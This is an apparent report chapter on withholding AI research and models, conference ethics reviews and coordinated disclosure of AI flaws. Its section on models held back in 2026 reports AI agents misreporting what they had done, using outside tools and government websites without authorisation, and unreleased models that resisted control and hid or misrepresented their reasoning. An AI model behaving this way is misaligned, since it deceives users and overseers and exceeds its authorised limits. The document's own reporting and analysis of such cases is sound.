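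The people involved still disagree about whether the caution over GPT-2 was worthwhile. In March 2025 OpenAI described it as an example of treating systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and attributed this to an old belief that highly capable AI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, said that none of it rested on that belief. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he argued that GPT-2 was an early case of the gradual deployment OpenAI now favours, and said that many security experts had thanked the company at the time. He worried that, under the new account, nobody could justify a delay without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

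Jack Clark, another of the OpenAI researchers, was more self-critical. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes him as saying that people who forecast AI risks may be right about what will happen but have "a poor record" of predicting when, at what scale and how severely. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20.

The lack of visible misuse in 2019 doesn't show whether delaying the release of the full GPT-2 model prevented harm. GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous, the delay may have discouraged people who would have misused it, or misuse may have happened where OpenAI could not see it. Each of these would have produced much the same record, and nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. The period after November 2019 is a better test of the danger, because anyone could then download the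 full model. If no large wave of abuse followed, that is evidence against the original fears, but it is not conclusive, because by then people had been warned and had some tools for detection.

The benefits of the delay are easier to document. It gave researchers time to produce the credibility studies, the detector and a public set of sample outputs. Other groups also copied the approach. Crootof noted that Hugging Face and AI21 Labs limited their own releases, as did the researchers behind Grover, who based their decision partly on OpenAI's argument. But the delay had drawbacks, mainly for academics who wanted to study the full model. Programmers and writers probably lost little, because they had already used the smaller versions to build tools for completing code and correcting grammar.

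GPT-2's release showed that a laboratory can release a model in stages, learn something between the stages and influence its peers for a while. It is poor evidence about whether withholding work prevents harm.

### The Paraphrase Project

A better example of withholding a finding comes from biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer's sequence could help produce a toxin or pathogen. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers preparing a case study for a workshop found that AI protein-design tools could alter dangerous proteins, such as ricin, so that the software failed to recognise them. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes their next step, a study called the Paraphrase Project.

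The researchers borrowed their procedure from computer security. For ten months they worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to test the screening software and develop patches. They delayed publication until DNA companies had widely adopted the fixes. The paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025, about two years after the discovery.

Even then the team had to decide how much to publish, because the methods and data could help someone get around screening. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything public so other scientists could reproduce and extend the work, while others wanted to limit what an attacker could learn. The team settled on tiered access, run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit.

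IBBIS holds the restricted data and code in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Researchers apply to IBBIS for access, stating who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with the material. A committee of biosecurity experts judges whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Successful applicants must sign an agreement suited to their request before they receive anything, and it includes a promise not to pass the material on.

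Under the arrangement, IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work indefinitely. Without funding, a restriction can easily become permanent secrecy, or lapse once the staff leave.

The Microsoft team built its tiered-access system before publishing, whereas biologists had none ready during the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers. The team also persuaded *Science* to accept a paper with restricted data. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

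The project had unusually favourable conditions. The defenders were a limited number of companies that could install a fix, and the researchers could brief them in private. By the reasoning in the previous section, delay should help most under these conditions.

It's also hard to say how much harm the project prevented. The evidence that the patches worked comes largely from their developers, and Microsoft calls the software much more resilient but doesn't claim it is fully secure. The study was done on computers, so it doesn't establish that anyone could make working toxins from the redesigned sequences. Nobody knows whether an attacker would have found the same weakness in those two years. Publication also revealed that the weakness had existed, which an access committee can't undo.

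Still, this is the strongest case so far for withholding a finding. The team kept it secret for a stated purpose, used the time to fix the problem, and then published. A bad actor could lie to the committee or a vetted researcher could leak the files, but both are harder than downloading them from a public website.

### DeepMind's embargo

In 2019, EFF warned that OpenAI's example might lead large companies to think secrecy was acceptable. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it much harder for its researchers to publish. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of that report, researchers now needed several approvals, and some papers had to wait six months. According to TechList's *Google DeepMind Delays AI Research Publications to Stay Ahead of Competitors*, the embargo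 applied to "strategic" research on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

The reported motive was commercial. Google researchers had openly published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI later used that design to build ChatGPT, so Google had reason to regret helping a competitor. But the restrictions went beyond useful inventions. Former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the company was reluctant to publish studies in which its Gemini models compared badly with rivals. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind had held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

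DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests, which doesn't really dispute the charge. The account relies on unnamed sources, though The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says that the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

The head of Iris.ai, a Norwegian company that builds AI tools for scientists, told The Next Web that the rules marked "the end of an era of openness". She doubted that DeepMind would now release a system like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as readily as it had. Her prediction is speculation, and her company benefits from open research. A six-month wait is also much milder than permanent secrecy. But unlike in the Paraphrase Project, nobody described a group of defenders who would use that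 time to fix anything.

Competition with OpenAI explains DeepMind's rules well enough without any change in the field's norms, so there is little reason to attribute them to OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2. The more troubling possibility is that companies can also use an internal review meant to catch misuse, like the one Google described in 2019, for commercial purposes. Managers who can stop a paper because it is dangerous can also stop one because it is embarrassing, and outsiders see only that no paper appeared.

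### Models held back in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason from GPT-2. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the company had planned to launch it within days or weeks. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was also more deceptive, not always telling users honestly what it had or had not done. It was also more likely to act without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

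OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model the company held back "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the decision a delay, but Zeff reported that OpenAI was dropping the release and would instead work on the safety of future, more capable models. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models until it had more safeguards. It did so after disclosing that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had exceeded their instructions and in some cases accessed government websites without authorisation.

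OpenAI worried about what people would do with GPT-2, but its concern with GPT-6.1 Astra was what the model would do in normal use. Vetting users would not solve that, because an agent could still do something an honest customer never asked for. The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to a carmaker keeping a faulty car off the market than to a journal withholding a recipe, and one scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* made the same comparison.

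Withholding an agent that ignores its limits also offers less protection than withholding GPT-2, which kept that model away from spammers. Customers can't use the agent, but the company's own staff may still run it, and it can reach the internet if the company has connected it. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported for Axios on 24 November that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's most serious safety incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face.

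More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

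Employees were also discussing whether to keep the most capable future models for internal use only. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. The spokesperson said Anthropic had already delayed the initial training of one recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

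Anonymous sources are hard to check, and claims that a product is too powerful to sell can work as advertising, as OpenAI's critics said in 2019. But these employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits before safety, which makes it less likely that they were promoting the company. Their account fits what OpenAI had said publicly about GPT-6.1 Astra.

If companies keep their best models to themselves, they can still publish what the models discover. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Withholding a model can concentrate power even when the company shares its findings, because only the company can use the model to look for more.

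When a company withholds a model because it behaves badly, other developers need to know what went wrong, since their own models may do the same. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but noted that the company had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Publishing the test results might teach people how to provoke the behaviour, but it would be far less risky than releasing the model.

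### Telling caution from advantage

Crootof calls it the "pretext problem" when researchers use safety as a cover for self-interest. She proposes that researchers who withhold something say what it can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can criticise a bad excuse. This works reasonably well for a model that the company has announced, but not for a paper that nobody outside the company knows exists.

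An outsider can also ask who benefits from the secrecy, whether it will end, and whether anyone who could reduce the danger gets access in the meantime. The table applies these questions to the four main cases.

| Case | What the company held back | When the secrecy ends | Who else had access | Commercial effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Model, training code and data | No date at first, then in stages over nine months | Four research partners | Publicity, good and bad |
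| Paraphrase Project | A finding, then its hazardous details | After the fixes for the finding; after a fall in risk for the details | DNA companies, then vetted researchers | Little obvious gain |
| DeepMind's papers | Findings | After six months for some papers | Nobody reported | Protects a lead over rivals |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Model | No planned release | Nobody reported | Lost a launch due within weeks |

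The Paraphrase Project looks like the clearest case of holding work back out of caution, and DeepMind's embargo the clearest case of doing so for competitive advantage. GPT-2 is harder to classify. OpenAI published enough for two students to rebuild the model, which a company guarding a trade secret would have avoided, but it also got a lot of publicity for a model that few people could examine.

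Companies rarely give up an imminent launch for show, so OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that its safety concerns were sincere. But an agent that misreports its own work is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have had commercial reasons too. A decision can be right even if it is also profitable. It matters more whether OpenAI would make the same decision when safety and profit conflict, which can't be judged from one case in which they may have agreed.

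Withholding findings is a harder test of a company's motives than withholding models. Safety might justify delaying a paper about a security flaw in a rival's product until the rival has fixed it, but it would not normally justify suppressing a comparison in which the company's own model does badly. If former DeepMind scientists are right that the company held back both kinds of findings, its suppression of unflattering comparisons is a reason to be more suspicious of why it held back the security research.

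These clues are of little use when the company controls all the evidence. Barez and another of the scientists who welcomed OpenAI's decision in September said that companies should not be the only ones to judge such cases. Barez wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how the decision was made. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments to set enforceable rules. An independent reviewer who could see the model, the test results and the withheld papers could assess directly whether the danger was real, without having to guess at the company's motives.

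## Do impact statements and ethics reviews at conferences change research?

Conferences review tens of thousands of papers a year and can set conditions for accepting them. In 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and eleven colleagues proposed using this power in "It's Time to Do Something", a post for a group of younger researchers within computing's main professional society. Computing papers routinely described a technology's possible benefits and left out its possible harms, so Hecht and his co-authors asked peer reviewers to insist that papers cover both. Hecht did not want reviewers to reject a paper because its likely effects were bad, as long as it described those effects fully.

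The proposal needed no new institution, because peer reviewers already help decide what conferences publish. But it would reduce harm only if writing about consequences led authors to change their work and reviewers could recognise an inadequate account. Conferences have since produced some evidence on both points.

### From a statement to a checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include an impact statement covering the ethical aspects of the work and its possible good and bad effects on society. It also piloted an ethics review, in which people with relevant expertise read papers that had raised ethical concerns among the technical reviewers.

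Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) sorted a sample of the impact statements by theme. Authors raised subjects including privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, but their statements varied in how specific they were and how certain they sounded. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the papers at the 2020 conference and compared them by region, type of employer and subject area. They also found that authors varied in how far they discussed harms alongside benefits.

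Impact statements are a useful record of how AI researchers think about consequences when asked. They are poor evidence of whether being asked changed the research, because authors have usually collected the data and trained the model by the time they write the paper. Some published papers also included vague statements, so authors could evidently meet the requirement without much thought.

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory impact statement after one year. In 2021 it introduced a checklist with questions on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. It drafted a code of ethics in 2022 and adopted it in 2023.

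NeurIPS still requires the checklist in its 2026 handbook, but not a section on broader impacts. Authors should consider possible harms and may discuss them anywhere in the paper, within the page limit. Those who run short of space can use the supplementary material, which reviewers don't have to read. Answering "no" to a checklist question is usually not a reason for rejection, and NeurIPS asks reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harm.

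The code is stricter. NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Authors should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. If they expose a security flaw, they should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. NeurIPS can reject work that breaks the code or later revoke its publication.

If the voice-cloning team submitted its paper to NeurIPS in May 2026, a technical reviewer or the area chair who manages the reviews could flag it as a possible breach of the code. In July, ethics reviewers would comment on the risks and suggest remedies, and the team could reply. The program chairs, not the ethics reviewers, could reject the paper on ethical grounds, but only in extreme cases. NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and says that when it has rejected papers on these grounds, it has given the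 authors guidance and invited them to resubmit.

Ethics can also affect a paper's score. On the 2026 review form, a paper with unaddressed ethical considerations can't earn either of the top two marks, and those considerations can justify the lowest. Reviewers have to notice the problem for any of this to help.

### How consistent are ethics flags?

The best evidence on whether reviewers notice ethical problems comes from 2021, when NeurIPS first ran its ethics review at full scale. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. NeurIPS had recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned two to each flagged paper.

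The ethics reviewers often asked authors only to discuss the problem in the paper. Sometimes they wanted more, such as extra experiments, a different dataset, or limits on who could obtain the data or code. NeurIPS made acceptance of eight papers conditional on specific changes, and eventually accepted all eight. It rejected one paper because the authors could not realistically have made the changes before the final version was due.

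NeurIPS also sent 882 papers to two independent committees that year to test how consistent its reviewing was. Reviewers flagged 23 papers in one set of reviews and 22 in the other, but only three papers received a flag in both.

If the two committees had flagged papers at random, they would have agreed on about 0.6 papers on average (23 × 22 / 882). They would have agreed on three or more only about 2% of the time, so the reviewers were probably responding to something in the papers. But when one committee flagged a paper, the other also flagged it only about one time in seven.

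The two committees agreed on about 96% of the papers, almost entirely because both left most papers unflagged. After correcting for chance agreement, the score is about 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By comparison, Birhane and colleagues' two graders scored 0.79. The 0.11 is rough, because one more paper flagged by both committees would have raised it to about 0.16, and one fewer would have lowered it to about 0.07.

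Ethics reviewers agreed with each other much more often. Of 202 flagged papers, each reviewed by two of them, both saw an ethical issue in about 39%, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed on the remaining 26%. Their score on the same scale was about 0.49. They judged a different set of papers, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the technical reviewer's decision to raise a flag is the weakest step. For 97% of the flagged papers, only one reviewer on the committee raised a concern.

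Some reviewers wrongly flagged papers because the results were badly presented. Others reported plagiarism, which the form had listed as an ethics issue by mistake. Reviewers also missed papers that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and papers on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. The organisers found these late, by searching submissions for keywords. The voice-cloning paper would therefore have been the kind of paper that reviewers overlooked.

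NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. Ethical concerns might have counted against the flagged papers, but reviewers also flagged papers they simply disliked, which were likely to be rejected anyway.

The table shows how often reviewers raised flags over three years.

| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% |
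| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% |

The 2021 figures leave out the datasets and benchmarks track, which joined the ethics review late. The other two rows come from NeurIPS (2023), which revised the count for 2022. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) had reported 419 flagged papers in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, which would make the rate about 4.6%.

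The NeurIPS ethics chairs took the lower rate of flagged papers in 2023 as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but the main-track data offer little support for this. In 2022, reviewers could flag a paper without choosing an area of concern, and 80 of the 362 flagged papers in the revised count listed no area. The 2023 form required reviewers to choose one. Excluding those 80 papers, the main-track rate rose from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023.

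The datasets track is better evidence of improvement, since its flag rate fell from 25% to 11%. Dataset creators may have become more careful about consent and privacy. But submissions to the track more than doubled in the same year, so the mix of papers may have changed too. Many of the earlier flags were also mistaken, since Luccioni and colleagues found no apparent ethical issue in 50 of the 81 dataset papers flagged in 2022. Of the 31 with confirmed issues, they rated 25 as serious and four as severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

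The ethics review may have had more influence outside the conference. Luccioni and colleagues reported that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had launched internal ethics reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as an impetus. An internal review can examine a project before the work is finished, which a conference cannot. But this account comes from the people who ran the NeurIPS process, and the institutions probably had other reasons too.

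### What authors do after a flag

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) tested whether authors change their research after an ethics flag. The study used ICLR because the conference publishes every submission and its reviews, even for rejected papers. Reviewers flagged 2,498 of 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026. The yearly number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, though the conference also grew rapidly.

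A total of 1,857 flagged papers were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn. Nishi and colleagues searched a database of scholarly work for later versions of these papers. Authors often change a paper's title or even its co-authors, so the search also used surnames and distinctive terms from the abstract. The researchers narrowed the 6,618 candidates to the 601 best matches, read each pair of papers, and confirmed 446 resubmissions.

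For each resubmission, the researchers found the concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. They then sorted the papers into five categories.

| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly wording, such as claims, limitations or discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
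| Mainly procedures, such as consent, oversight, access or release | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or evaluations | 5 | 1% |

Of the 446 papers, 370 (83%) had no relevant changes or mainly changes in wording. For the other 76, researchers took steps such as removing identifying details, obtaining IRB review, adding safety evaluations or changing who could access the data.

This study is the most direct evidence on whether conference ethics reviews affect research, but it covers only papers that ICLR did not accept. It leaves out roughly 640 flagged papers that ICLR accepted, whose authors had the most reason to satisfy reviewers. The study therefore measures only the effect a flag has after the conference no longer has leverage over the authors, and the total effect could be larger.

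The study also could not detect projects that authors abandoned because of a flag. The search found no confirmed resubmission for 1,411 papers. Some authors may have given up for other reasons or not yet published a new version, and the search may have missed some resubmissions. But if flags led authors to abandon one in ten of these projects, that would be 141, nearly twice the 76 that visibly changed.

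Some authors were probably right to change nothing. If about 35% of the ICLR flags were mistaken, the share that two ethics reviewers agreed were mistaken at NeurIPS in 2021, only about 290 of the 446 papers had a real problem. Even if all 76 papers that changed in substance were among those 290, they made up only about a quarter of them. Mistaken flags therefore explain some of the lack of change, but probably not most of it.

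The count of 76 changes may also overstate the effect of the flags. Authors often add tests or improve their data between submissions anyway, and the study had no comparison group of unflagged papers. Four researchers classified the papers by hand and met regularly to calibrate their judgments, but they did not report how often they agreed.

To find out why authors changed so little, the researchers read the complete review histories of 25 cases. Authors often replied at length to ethical criticism while reviewers could still raise their scores. Some made partial concessions that did not appear in the later version. In most cases, only one of the three to five reviewers raised the ethical concern, and the others wrote about technical issues. In at least one case, the reviewer most concerned about ethics gave the paper a 6, while the others gave it a 4 or 5. Authors who wanted a better result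 at the next conference had more to gain from fixing the technical problems.

The researchers also invited 25 authors to an interview, but only three responded. One described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers" and another compared it to a coin flip. The third had accepted some of the criticism and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of data labelling, but still thought the main objection was about presentation. Three people are too few to represent the field, but their accounts are consistent with the review histories.

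Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially tell the next conference about earlier ethics flags, and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer could then check whether a problem remained. This would keep ethics concerns from being lost when a paper is rejected. Mistaken flags would also carry over, so it matters that authors could contest them and that the earlier judgment would not bind the new conference. The researchers also propose an ethics review before authors finish their experiments.

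### Compulsory ethics sections in computer security

Computer security conferences have gone further than NeurIPS in making authors write about ethics. Their concern goes back to the 2000s, when researchers disagreed about whether it was acceptable to infiltrate botnets, networks of hijacked computers. It grew after the "Hypocrite Commits" affair, in which researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted deliberately flawed code to Linux, the open-source operating system, without its developers' consent. A leading security conference caused a public row by accepting the resulting paper for 2021.

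*Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) traces how the four top security conferences have addressed research ethics, based on 99 calls for papers and interviews with ten senior and ten junior researchers. USENIX Security first mentioned ethics in its call for papers in 2013, and the other three had done so by 2017. From 2022, USENIX Security and two of the others set up research ethics committees. Reviewers flag a paper to the committee, one or two members question its authors, and the committee advises the program chairs, who decide.

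Authors began writing more about ethics before any of the four conferences required it. Hantke and colleagues searched accepted papers for terms such as "review board" and "ethical concerns". The terms were almost absent in the late 2000s, but by 2024 they appeared in 22.3% of papers across the four conferences and 28.3% of those at USENIX Security. Some of this growth may come from an increase in research on how people use security tools, which often needs ethical approval.

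For its 2025 conference, USENIX required an ethics section in every paper. Authors also had to attest that they had considered the ethics of the research and that their plans for after publication were ethical. The second attestation at least relates to harm that the results could cause.

According to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), the 2026 guidelines required authors to write a stakeholder analysis, which identifies the people and organisations a project could affect and how. Authors were also asked to explain what they had done to reduce harm and why they had decided to go ahead. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the stakeholder analysis was missing or inadequate.

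In July 2026, USENIX announced that the ethics appendix would be "no longer mandatory" but strongly encouraged for its 2027 conference (*Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers*, 2026). Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission, and the chairs can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX did not explain the change, but it said it expected most papers to need only limited ethical analysis, with serious effort reserved for work with new or substantial risks.

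Citing a message from the conference's program chairs, Hantke and colleagues write that the compulsory rule led to a rejection rate of over 20% in the first of the two submission cycles for 2025, mainly because papers lacked an ethics section. *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes figures from the chairs' message that allow a partial check. The conference rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) for breaking its submission rules, 245 of them in the first cycle.

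The 245 papers are more than 20% of the first cycle only if that cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions, or about 51% of the year's total. That is plausible, since two equal cycles would give 20.5%, but the quoted figures don't confirm it. The figures also cover every breach of the submission rules, such as formatting errors, so they don't show how many papers left out the ethics section.

Whatever the exact figure, the organisers rejected these papers for breaking submission rules, and the research itself may not have been unethical. Some authors may not have realised that the section was compulsory. In a summary of changes dated August 2024, shortly before the first deadline, USENIX (2024) mentioned only an extra page "to discuss ethics considerations". In a later version, USENIX called the discussion mandatory. For the second cycle, the organisers also specified the section's title and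 position, and administrative rejections fell to 105. Authors had apparently learned to follow the rules, but had not necessarily become more careful about harm.

More than half of the 20 participants interviewed said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their research. One said they had thought more about ethics for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference. Another argued for a universal requirement because the worst problems come from authors "that don't realize that ethics is applicable". This is a good argument against letting authors decide whether they need an ethics section.

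Participants also described complying without serious reflection. Two junior researchers said they had copied wording from other papers or used a language model to write the section. A former program chair said that almost everyone they had talked to hated the new rule, mainly because of the automatic rejections. Another senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which lead people to reuse passwords or choose weak ones. Six participants thought that some work, such as certain cryptographic studies, did not need a detailed discussion.

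Hantke and colleagues still recommend a compulsory section with clear exceptions. They suggest a short checklist that authors could use to see whether their paper is exempt. They also want the conferences to agree on stable rules, since half of the participants complained that the rules changed from year to year. One participant had seen one of the top four conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another then accept it.

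These interviews show what researchers think of the rules but don't measure what the rules achieve. People who volunteer for an interview about ethics probably care about it more than most, and participants may have wanted to appear conscientious. The interviewers told them to ignore practical limits when judging new proposals, so they probably supported adding more committees and training than the conferences could sustain.

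### Education or enforcement?

Bengio and colleagues described the NeurIPS ethics reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". The inconsistent flagging of papers is a good reason not to punish authors automatically. If NeurIPS had rejected every flagged paper in 2021, it would have turned away about 70 in which neither ethics reviewer saw a problem, and it would still have missed any problems in papers that nobody flagged.

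Punishment could also discourage honesty. If the voice-cloning team expected its paper to be rejected for admitting that the method would help fraudsters, it would have a reason to describe the risk vaguely or leave it out. Strict rules would also affect researchers unequally. Luccioni and colleagues note that IRB access and the relevant laws vary greatly between countries, which is why NeurIPS did not require authors to use an IRB.

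But authors seem to do much more when acceptance depends on it. The ICLR review histories are the more persuasive evidence, since some authors conceded a point while their scores were at stake and dropped the concession afterwards. There is also a difference between conferences, as all eight papers that NeurIPS accepted conditionally in 2021 met their conditions, whereas only 17% of the resubmissions traced from ICLR changed in substance. That comparison is unfair, though, because NeurIPS chose those eight papers after experts had found a serious problem that the authors could fix in time.

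The security researchers largely agreed that conferences need the power to reject papers on ethical grounds. A former program chair told Hantke and colleagues that if nobody ever loses a paper for unethical behaviour, people inclined to act unethically have no incentive to stop. Most participants saw rejection as a last resort, after the authors have had a chance to respond. Two dismissed the objection that rejected authors can publish elsewhere, saying that a paper in a lesser venue has little impact and does little for a career.

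That reply is more convincing for harm done during research than for harm caused by the results. A researcher who wants a prestigious publication may treat participants better if mistreating them would get the paper rejected. But a fraudster can use a voice-cloning method whether it appeared at NeurIPS or only as a preprint. Rejection would still make such projects less attractive to future authors, but it would not remove the rejected paper from circulation.

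What a conference enforces also matters. USENIX Security enforced the presence of an ethics section, which authors could satisfy with a page of text. NeurIPS attached its eight conditions to particular papers after experts had read them. If the voice-cloning team had not yet released its model, a condition could require the team to keep the weights private or share them only with people who build detectors. Such conditions take much more reviewer time per paper, but few papers would need them. Organisers would first have to find those papers more reliably. Bengio and colleagues recommended automated searches for common problems early in the process, and security researchers have also suggested checking a random sample of papers that nobody flagged.

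None of these studies could measure how a requirement affects researchers before they submit, which may be its main benefit. An author who expects to write an ethics section might choose a safer dataset or drop a project, and no comparison of submitted papers would reveal either choice.

Researchers could partly test the requirement's effect by comparing USENIX Security papers from 2026, when the analysis was compulsory, with those from 2027, when it is optional. If most risky papers still include a careful discussion, the requirement may have helped establish a habit. If only authors who already cared about ethics continue, it probably changed authors' papers more than their thinking. To learn whether it changed the research, someone would have to ask authors about projects they altered or abandoned before submission.

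## How are flaws in AI systems disclosed before publication?

Conference reviewers first see a paper when the research is finished. Someone who finds a flaw in a system already in use can act earlier by following coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security, though only parts of it suit AI models.

### The procedure for software

Suppose a researcher finds that a web browser leaks its users' passwords to malicious websites. She sends the browser's maker a private report that explains how to reproduce the problem. The maker acknowledges the report, confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is. Its engineers then write a patch that removes the flaw and send it to users as an update. The researcher publishes once the patch is out or a deadline has passed, often 90 days after her report. The flaw also gets a public identifier, usually a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and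 Exposures (CVE) list, so that everyone can tell which flaw a patch or warning refers to.

If a flaw has no obvious owner, or the owner doesn't reply, the researcher can turn to a coordinator, such as the centre at Carnegie Mellon that the US government funded after the Morris worm. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) note in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* that if attackers would probably use such a flaw, the researcher may tell only a coordinator or a trusted group.

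The procedure is a compromise between secrecy and full disclosure. In the 1990s many software companies preferred to keep flaws quiet, and some left reported ones unrepaired for months. Supporters of full disclosure responded by publishing full details immediately, notably on the Bugtraq mailing list. This embarrassed companies into acting, but it gave attackers the details before users had any protection. In 2000 the Carnegie Mellon centre settled on publishing flaws 45 days after a report, whether or not a patch existed. Google's Project Zero, a team that has looked for flaws in other companies' software since 2014, later helped make 90 days the usual limit.

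The deadline for publishing a flaw matters because the company pays for the repair while its customers bear most of the harm. If nobody else knows about the flaw, the company can keep postponing the work. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that outside disclosure has greatly sped up patches. But a deadline only works if companies believe the researcher will keep to it. Tech Brew reports that Google and Microsoft fell out in 2015 after Google kept rigidly to its 90-day deadline and published a flaw.

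From 2021, Project Zero gave users 30 extra days to install a patch if the company had finished it within the 90-day deadline. In July 2025 it also began announcing, about a week after reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. Willis (2025) presented this as a trial to increase transparency. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) expressed "mixed feelings" about it. The notices contain no technical details, but attackers can learn from them which products have an unrepaired flaw.

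### What changes when the flaw is in a model

A software patch can remove a flaw completely. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) argues that the only way to be certain of removing a flaw from a language model is to retrain it from scratch, which costs too much to do after every discovery. Developers can instead train the model a little further or filter its inputs and outputs, but these measures may stop the reported behaviour without stopping close variants of it. This makes a disclosure deadline harder to set, because it may never be clear that the flaw is fixed.

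Confirming a report can be difficult because a model may behave badly on one attempt and well on the next. Companies also change their online models without users noticing, so a researcher may be unable to reproduce a problem she saw last month or tell whether the company fixed it. Longpre and colleagues say that developers need to know the exact model, its version and how the researcher accessed it, since the same model can behave differently inside another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field for the model's name but not for its version or how it was accessed.

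A single flaw can affect many companies' models, because developers train similar systems in similar ways. The researcher then has to find and warn each company herself, and everyone has to wait for the slowest company. There is little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, and former DeepMind scientists have said the company blocked a paper on weaknesses in an OpenAI model. The same problem arises in software when many products share a component, but software has coordinators with long experience of such cases.

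Other flaws are social, such as a model that might give dangerous medical advice or rate job applicants unfairly. Demonstrating such a flaw may take hundreds of test conversations, and the company may not agree that it is a flaw. The case for a private warning is also weaker. Attackers gain little from learning that a hiring tool disadvantages women, while applicants would benefit from knowing immediately. A 90-day wait might mostly protect the company's reputation, though a short one would still give it a chance to correct mistakes in the research.

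A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) tracked 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security database had flagged as unsafe, for example because loading them could run hidden code. It found references to 3,757 of these models in more than 5,000 public code repositories. A reference doesn't prove that anyone still runs the model, and some references may date from before the warning, but the public flags had not removed the models from circulation. The developers of these repositories have a reason to switch to a safer version, but someone who downloads a model to misuse it has no reason to install a fix, and the victims may never use the model themselves.

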